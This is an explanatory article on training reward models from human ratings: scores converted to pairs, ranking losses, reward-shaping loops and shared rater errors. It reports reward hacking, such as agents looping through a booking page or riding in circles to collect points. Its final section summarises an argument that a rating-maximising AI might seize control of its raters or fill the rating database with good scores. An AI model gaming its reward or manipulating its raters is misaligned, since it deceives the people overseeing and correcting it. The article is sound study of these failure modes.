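White and colleagues set the boundaries to match the share of clips that people gave each rating. If people gave the lowest rating to 10% of the clips, the lowest range covers the 10% with the lowest predicted totals.

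Adding 100 to every total, or doubling them all, leaves the rescaled totals unchanged. The raw reward therefore has no fixed zero, even though people rated each clip on its own. A developer who wants a zero point has to work it out from the boundaries.

### Turning scores into pairs

For the third method, the developer takes two outputs that one rater scored for the same goal, notes which got the higher score, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss:

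−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))))

Here r1 is the prediction for the output with the higher score. The loss is 0.13 if r1 is 2 points above the other prediction and 2.13 if it is 2 points below.

Pairing two scores from the same rater for the same goal cancels the rater and goal terms of the mixed model, because the rater's generosity and the goal's ease affect both scores equally. Only the difference in quality and the noise remain. A rater who spreads scores widely produces a larger gap but, noise aside, the same winner. If the developer pairs scores from different raters or different goals, the corresponding terms no longer cancel.

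The zero cancels as well. Scores of +5 and +1 produce the same pair as scores of −1 and −5.

Ties also lose data, because a pair with equal scores has no winner and the developer usually drops it. The chance of a tie is the sum of the squares of each score's share of the ratings. If scores spread evenly over all eleven values, it is 11 × (1/11)² = 9%. If raters use only three values, equally often, a third of pairs tie. If 70% of bookings get +5 and the rest spread evenly over the other ten values, half of all pairs tie, and the developer mostly drops evidence that the agent did well.

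About 27% of the response pairs in HelpSteer2 had equal helpfulness scores on a five-step scale. When the annotators compared the two responses directly, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of these ties. Counting tied outputs as equally good would therefore often be wrong.

Converting ratings to pairs can make a dataset look larger than it is. Twelve scores from one rater for one goal produce 66 pairs, and 24 scores produce 276, but the pairs contain no judgements beyond the original scores. Unless the developer weights the pairs, a rater who scores twice as many outputs for a goal counts about four times as much. A rater who scores only one output per goal contributes no pairs.

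Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, try to keep some information about the size of the gap. They convert scores from 0 to 10 into pairs, but train the model to predict that the higher-scored attempt wins with probability

1 − 1 / (2 × (gap + 2)²)

A gap of 1 point gives a target of 94%, and a gap of 10 points gives 99.7%. Liu and colleagues say that the target approaches 50% when scores are similar, but with the setting they use, it stays far above 50%. In the Bradley-Terry model, 94% corresponds to a reward difference of 2.8 and 99.7% to a difference of 5.7. Making the gap ten times as wide therefore only about doubles the reward difference.

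### Ranking one output from each score

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a loss that uses the order of the ratings without splitting them into pairs. At each training step they pick one clip from every rating class, rank the clips by predicted total reward, and minimise the average of

(predicted rank − rating)²

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so small changes to the model usually wouldn't change the loss. Kharyal and colleagues use smoothed ranks, which can take values between whole numbers.

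They object that White and colleagues' loss pulls all clips with the same rating towards the middle of that rating's range, even though two bookings can both deserve +3 without being equally good. They prove that, if the ratings contain no noise, the ranking loss accepts every reward function that puts the rating classes in the right order and rejects all others. White and colleagues' loss, however, can reject the true reward function.

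This guarantee covers only the order of the outcomes. A reward function that gives 100 to a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city and 101 to a perfect booking satisfies it, as long as all other outcomes fall between them in the right order. If a rater uses only −5, 0 and +1, the ranks are 0, 1 and 2, so the five-point gap counts the same as the one-point gap.

Picking one clip per class also gives rare ratings a lot of influence. If a dataset contains a single −5, that clip appears in every training step. This helps when disasters are rare and important, but it is a problem if the −5 was a mistake. Kharyal and colleagues show that the loss can still recover the right order despite random errors, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

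### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the most closely matched test of regression against the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with regression on human ratings and, separately, with the Bradley-Terry loss on human comparisons of the same responses.

Each comparison also has a strength m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The regular version ignores m. The margin version subtracts m from the difference between the two predicted scores, so the model has to score a much better response further above the other one. The scaled version multiplies the loss by m, so mistakes on pairs with a strong preference add more to the loss.

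They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to give the higher score to the better of two responses.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on the comparisons | 93.7 |
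| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons hardly matters if training uses the strength of preference. Combining the two worked best, which is a more useful finding for a developer. Converting the ratings into pairs gave no improvement over regression, presumably because the model had already learned from those ratings, while real comparisons added new information. Extrapolating the second stage's changes to the model raised the score further, to 94.1.

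The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly by its RewardBench score. When they later removed 42 of about 10,000 requests because they overlapped with the benchmark, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. This 0.4-point drop is larger than the 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled loss.

Filtering also improved the combined model's RewardBench score. The model scored 92.7 when Wang and colleagues kept the most disputed items, and 92.3 when they also used all the annotations instead of the three closest. But every RewardBench task has a designated winner, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the model judges responses to requests on which people reasonably disagree.

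A reward model's result on RewardBench also doesn't depend on whether its zero is meaningful. The best model gave the benchmark's responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

### People rating simulated robots

White and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons in a study of 20 people, each of whom trained one of three simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Participants spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Ratings had only two values, such as "good" and "bad".

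On average, people gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison covers two clips, so people judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that comparisons take less time per item.

The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. White and colleagues also report that ratings did consistently better among the three most successful participants for running and for swimming, but this is weak evidence because those participants were chosen by their results. Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

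One of the researchers tested longer scales by rating the running robot with two to eight values, repeating each test three times. Three to seven values worked better than two or eight. Survey researchers recommend roughly the same range, but this result comes from a single rater who helped design the method, and nobody in the study used eleven values.

Kharyal and colleagues let raters choose how many steps to use on the rating scale and add a lower score if they saw something worse than anything before it. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. They used between 4 and 12 steps.

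The researchers trained separate reward models on 100 ratings from each person, using either the ranking loss or White and colleagues' loss. The table shows the robots' average final reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Ranking loss | White and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant. Each person had their own reward models, so one person's 3 didn't have to mean the same as another's. Developers usually pool goal-relative ratings from many people, which the study doesn't test.

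Extending the scale is also a problem for a developer who needs each score to keep the same meaning. A rater who has already given −5 to an AI for buying a refundable ticket to the wrong city has no lower score left for buying a non-refundable one. Showing raters some very bad outputs during practice, before they settle on what −5 means, should help prevent this.

### Simulated ratings

Many experiments use simulated scores calculated from the task's true reward, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. These scores won't be too generous, bunched together or based on a misread goal unless the researchers add those errors.

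In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback for ten robot-control and driving tasks. Two of these were ratings from 1 to 10, which they fitted by regression, and comparisons, which they fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss. The others were demonstrations, corrections, scores for typical situations, and comparisons of those situations.

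Metz and colleagues found that no type of feedback was best on every task, and other types often matched or beat comparisons. Their simulation suited both ratings and comparisons, because equal steps in the ratings represented equal steps in the true reward, as regression assumes, and they left out comparisons between clips with nearly the same reward. When they added noise, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on scores for typical situations.

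Averaging the reward models for all six feedback types matched the best single type on one running task, but did no better than the average type on a walking task. So combining feedback doesn't always help, though it did in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the trained robot performed. The robot did badly on one task where the correlation was high, and almost as well as an expert on another where it was low. A developer should therefore test the trained agent as well as the reward model.

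The number of rating values had no consistent effect in White and colleagues' simulations. Using more values improved the performance of a two-legged walking robot but worsened that of a four-legged one. The researchers suspect the four-legged robot did worse because they used evenly spaced boundaries to generate the ratings.

The method's settings may matter as much as the rating scale. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a report on work in progress, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of the same method, again with simulated ratings. With six rating values, the running robot's average reward ranged from 324 to 453 depending on k, with no clear pattern. With two values, replacing one mathematical function inside the reward model raised the average reward from 130 to almost 300. An experiment that changes the number of rating values without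 retuning the model may therefore mislead.

Kharyal and colleagues also ran larger tests with simulated ratings. On three tasks with a fixed set of clips, agents trained with the ranking loss either learned faster or reached a higher reward than those trained with White and colleagues' loss. In six further tasks, where ratings arrived during training, their full method learned significantly faster than every alternative in three and reached a higher final reward in four. The alternatives included three methods that learn from comparisons. These used twice as many clips, because a comparison of two clips counted the same as a rating of one. The full method also used a different way of choosing which clips to rate, so the ranking loss may not explain the whole advantage.

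### Checking that the model uses the goal

None of the robot reward models takes a goal as input. Each learned a single task, so the goal never changed. A reward model for goal-relative ratings has to handle many goals, but it could predict the ratings in an ordinary test set well without using the goal. Agents mostly try to do what users ask, so a dataset will contain many cases where an agent booked a refundable ticket for a user who wanted one, and few where the user didn't care. A model can then learn to rate refundable tickets highly whatever the goal.

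*RLBFF* showed that a suitable stated principle can improve a reward model's judgements, but Pitis and colleagues found a reward model whose judgements barely changed when they reversed the instruction. A developer can check for this by having both people and the reward model score the same output against two different goals, then comparing the changes in their scores. If the user's message states the goal, the message has to change too.

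This example uses invented figures for two reward models. The first goal is "book a refundable flight to Madrid for under $400", and the second is "book the cheapest flight to Madrid, I am definitely going".

| Output | Human score, first goal | Human score, second goal | Human change | Change in model 1 | Change in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket for $310, the cheapest fare | −4 | +5 | +9 | +7 | +1 |
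| Refundable ticket for $385 | +5 | +2 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| No booking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple summary is the slope:

slope = sum of (human change × model change) / sum of (human change)²

A slope of 1 means that the model's predictions change as much as people's scores do, and a slope of 0 means that they don't change with people's scores at all. Model 1 has a slope of (63 + 6) / 90 = 0.77. Model 2 has a slope of 9 / 90 = 0.10, so it has learned almost nothing about goals, although it has learned something about tickets.

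Noise in the human scores makes the slope look too low. If each score has 1.5 points of noise and the true changes are typically 4 points, even a perfect model would have a slope of about 16 / (16 + 4.5) = 0.78. Averaging five raters for each score would raise it to about 0.95. It is best to have different people, assigned at random, score the two versions, because someone who sees the same ticket twice may exaggerate the difference or repeat the first score.

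Some goal swaps are harder tests than others. Replacing the Madrid goal with "count the bananas" tests only whether the model can detect that a flight is unrelated to the goal. Deleting the word "refundable" is a harder test, because the model's rating has to depend on which part of the goal the ticket satisfied. The developer should also include goals that never appeared in training.

For models trained on pairs of outputs that share a goal, the developer should check how the gap between two outputs' scores changes when the goal is swapped. These models' predictions can contain an arbitrary constant for each goal, so a rise of 6 in a single output's score could be meaningless. In the table, people rated the $385 ticket 9 points above the $310 ticket for the first goal and 3 points below it for the second. A model that uses the goal should also reverse the order.

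If the model fails, the developer can collect more ratings of the same outputs against different goals, and can also use them to form pairs with the same output but different goals. If one rater gives the $310 ticket −4 for the first goal and +5 for the second, the rater's generosity and the general appeal of a cheap ticket affect both scores equally, so only the goal can explain which score is higher.

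## What a learner does with the sign of the score

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the policy to earn high predicted scores. Whitfill and Slocum proved that if the policy gets one score per finished answer, adding 3 to every score doesn't change which answer is best.

The zero point does matter for an agent that adds up its scores from every step, because the extra 3 points then count once per step. Longer attempts earn more if the average score is positive, but the agent can do better by ending early if it is negative.

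### An agent that never pays

Suppose booking a flight takes four steps: opening a fare, entering the passenger's name, adding the ticket to the basket and paying. A rater scoring progress gives +5 to the payment and +2 to every other step forward. A step back gets only −1, because closing a page does little harm.

Finishing in four steps earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 11. Opening the fare page and closing it again earns 2 − 1 = 1, so repeating this for 40 steps earns 20. An agent that maximises the total will therefore keep opening and closing the fare page, even though each score looks reasonable on its own.

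Developers usually give later scores less weight. With a discount factor γ, the agent multiplies a score t steps ahead by γ^t. The discounted total is then 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 5γ³ for finishing and (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²) for looping forever.

| Discount factor | Finishing | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.07 | 5.79 |
| 0.95 | 9.99 | 10.77 |

The loop becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.945. A lower factor prevents the loop but makes the agent short-sighted. At 0.90, a score 20 steps ahead counts for 12% of its value.

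Subtracting the same number from every score also changes which behaviour is best. In the next table, scores are not discounted and the agent can give up at once for a total of 0.

| Subtracted from every score | Finishing in 4 steps | Looping for 40 steps | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

Looping is best with the original scores, finishing is best if 1 is subtracted from every step's score, and giving up is best if 3 is subtracted. A rater who is one point too generous at every step could therefore turn an agent that finishes into one that loops. Comparisons between single steps don't solve this, because adding the same constant to all the reward model's scores doesn't change how the steps compare.

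### Charging for lost progress

Scoring the step back −2 removes the incentive to loop. Opening and closing the page then earns nothing overall, while finishing still earns 11.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this result. They give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

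γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. This is potential-based shaping, and it doesn't change which policies are best.

Without discounting, the extra rewards over an attempt add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, because the potentials in between cancel. Every route between the same two situations therefore earns the same extra reward, and a detour gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, any other change to the rewards except multiplying them all by a positive number can make a worse policy look best.

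For the flight, the potential could be 0 at the start, rise by 2 with each of the first three steps, and stay at 6 after payment. The task itself gives a reward of 5 for paying. Without discounting, this gives +2 for a step forward, −2 for a step back and +5 for the payment. With a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives 1.9 for opening the fare and −2 for closing it, so a loop of opening and closing is worth 1.9 − 0.95 × 2 = 0. If the rater uses +2 and −2 instead, looping forever is worth about 1.03, far less than finishing.

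In a well-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20–50 metres in radius around the starting point. Their account is quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

Raters are unlikely to make their penalties match their rewards without help. A developer can instead ask them to score the situation before the first step and after each step, then use the change in score as the reward. DeepMind's agents in the simulated house earned rewards this way, although their scores came from a reward model. If a rater scores every situation too generously by the same amount, the excess cancels out. The method takes little extra work because the score after one step also serves as the score before the next, so four steps need only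 five scores.

### Why human feedback creates loops

People who train agents often praise them even when the agents are doing badly. In a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, people taught an agent a simulated cooking task. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when performance is generally worst. Over the whole study, 69.8% of the feedback was positive.

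Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their earlier experiments, where 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the 45 had taught agents that couldn't clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris.

One study uses the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns more reward than punishment each time round. It tested how much damage such loops do, using 19 reward models fitted to people's feedback on a driving task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted reward when they failed than when they reached the top.

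The trainers had originally taught agents that responded only to immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted agent. In an earlier paper on the same problem, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone tested this with 42 people, who taught a simulated robot to find water in a small maze. Each robot used one of five discount factors during training. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a positive circuit.

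Some trainers adapted. When the robot gave future rewards full or nearly full weight, most trainers punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer in another group reported that only the punishment key worked. But punishing more overall wasn't always enough, because half of the trainers whose feedback was mostly negative still created a positive circuit, a loop of actions that earns more reward than punishment.

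Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) offer an explanation for this behaviour in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They had people train a virtual animal, either by judging isolated actions or by giving feedback while it learned. They compared two accounts of what the trainers expected, one in which the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible and one in which it treats feedback as information about which actions are right. The second account fitted people's feedback better in both experiments.

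*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) drew the same distinction and again concluded that people use feedback to communicate. This would explain the uneven scores in the flight example. If +2 means "yes, that way" and −1 means "no, not that way", a rater has no reason to make the two cancel out. But a standard reinforcement learner adds them up, so it can increase its total by repeatedly making a mistake and correcting it.

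### What each remedy costs

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats a score as a complete judgement of an action. It learns to predict the scores and picks the action with the highest predicted score, ignoring any later rewards. The booking agent would choose the +2 action over the −1 action at each step and then pay. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect its choice, because every action's predicted score changes by the same amount.

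The drawback is that the rater has to plan ahead, for example by recognising when cancelling a poor booking deserves a high score. When Knox and Stone blocked the path that successful robots had learned, 9 of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water within 100 steps, but none with a factor below 0.9 did.

In the experiment with those far-sighted robots, reaching the water didn't end the task. The robot returned to the start and could earn more reward. Robots with a factor of 0.99 succeeded most often, although the differences between most of the factors were small. In the flight example, an agent that likewise always has another booking to make earns an average of 11 / 4 = 2.75 points per step by finishing and only 0.5 by looping. Adding 3 to every score raises both averages by 3 and doesn't change the best choice.

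This remedy depends on how well the agent can plan. The maze had only 30 positions, so the robot could keep updating its estimates for all of them. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updated nearby positions, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 when it updated every position. They suspect that praise made familiar places look better than unexplored ones, whose estimated value was still 0. Agents that face far more situations are likely to have the same difficulty.

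Christiano proposes something close to TAMER in *Approval directed agents*, another essay on Arbital. His agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can take hours and use computers and assistants, because most of the ratings are hypothetical. Christiano expects an agent with a careless overseer to do mediocre work rather than pursue a wrong goal.

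He accepts that the agent can't make better decisions than both it and the overseer can recognise. In chess, the agent would play moves that the overseer considers good, which may not be the best ones. Having the overseer judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, could partly overcome this limit.

The size of the scores also matters when the agent is uncertain. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to every other, the agent drives across, because crossing is most likely to be best. Christiano suggests penalising a collapse far more than excessive caution, or giving high ratings only to crossings the agent knows are safe.

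A scale from −5 to +5 has little room for the larger penalty. Suppose crossing the bridge safely gets +5, waiting gets +3 and a collapse gets −5. With a 1% chance of collapse, crossing has an expected score of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−5) = 4.9, so the agent still crosses. The collapse would have to score below −195 to make waiting better. Raters therefore have to mark down the risky decision even when the bridge holds.

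Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline, often the agent's expected total score, but this doesn't necessarily stop the agent from looping. If the baseline is 15, finishing the booking counts as 11 − 15 = −4 and 40 steps of looping count as 20 − 15 = +5, so looping is still better. This kind of baseline reduces noise without changing which behaviour is best.

Subtracting a number from every step's score can remove the loop, as subtracting 1 did for the flight booking, but the right number depends on the task. A perfect booking averages 2.75 points per step, so subtracting 2.75 would make finishing worth the same as giving up. COACH assumes that raters already score actions relative to the agent's usual behaviour, so it needs no subtraction if they do.

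Making every score negative would also remove the loop. Knox and Stone reject this because the agent could then prefer a quick failure to a slow success. A booking agent that loses points until the attempt ends might score highest by crashing the website.

The remaining option is to score the whole attempt once. Forty steps of opening and closing a page would get 0, and a good booking would get +5. The agent can't collect points along the way, and adding a constant to every score has no effect unless the agent can avoid being scored. But a single score doesn't show which step caused the result. If the agent takes 39 sensible steps, then buys a non-refundable ticket and gets −4, that score applies to all 40 steps, and the agent may need many attempts to learn that the last one was the mistake. The rater also has to read the whole record.

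### Errors that survive averaging

Neither these remedies nor averaging corrects a mistake that all the raters share. For example, raters who look only at the price might give +4 to a refundable $385 ticket that deserves +5, and +5 to a non-refundable $310 ticket that deserves −4.

Before training, the agent buys the refundable ticket 90% of the time. Training then teaches it to buy whichever ticket gets the higher rating.

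| | Average rating | Average correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−4) = 4.1 |
| After training | 5 | −4 |

Before training, the average rating is exactly right because the raters' errors on the two tickets cancel. Training favours the ticket they overrate, so the errors no longer cancel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, takes this argument much further. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, quotes his claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts their ratings perfectly must also predict these errors, so it gives high scores to the cases that fool people. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

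Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic rather than just lose some value. Wentworth agrees that small errors are tolerable if the model is approximately right everywhere, but he thinks human ratings are far from right in many situations, especially ones a powerful system could create for itself. Such a system might control what the raters see, force them to press the approval button, or fill the database with good ratings.

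Tyre replies that raters would punish such behaviour during training. Wentworth answers that the system might learn to avoid it only because the real raters would object. Once it could control those raters, the same reasoning would lead it to do so. Tyre suggests that the system might instead learn a simpler rule, such as never violating bodily autonomy, before it understood how the rating process worked. Wentworth accepts that such rules may form, but expects a more general intelligence to rely on them less. Tyre finds the argument plausible but remains wary of predictions about superintelligence, partly because GPT-4 had surprised him.

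Wentworth also says that Yudkowsky's claim applies only if training produces a system that maximises ratings. A system that instead learned what people value from the same ratings could behave well, though Wentworth doubts that training on ratings would produce one.

One commenter argues that maximising a flawed measure need not destroy what people value. Suppose a rating is the true value plus an independent error. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors, the highest-rated outcomes will mostly be good. Another commenter replies that the error may depend on the true value, and that ratings may stop tracking that value altogether in unfamiliar situations. The first commenter agrees that assuming independence is probably the result's biggest weakness.

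The flight example lacks that independence, because the error is largest for the worst ticket. It also shows that a shared mistake and training that rewards it are enough to cause a loss, even if the system doesn't plan to deceive or control anyone. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the much stronger assumption that the system maximises ratings in situations far beyond those people rated.

A developer can look for shared mistakes by sending the outputs with the highest predicted scores to people with more time and information. In the flight example, the highest-scored tenth of the bookings before training are all non-refundable tickets, so anyone who opened the fare conditions would find the error at once. In a random sample, only one booking in ten would reveal it. The developer should repeat the check as training continues, because the agent may find mistakes that its earlier outputs didn't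 expose.
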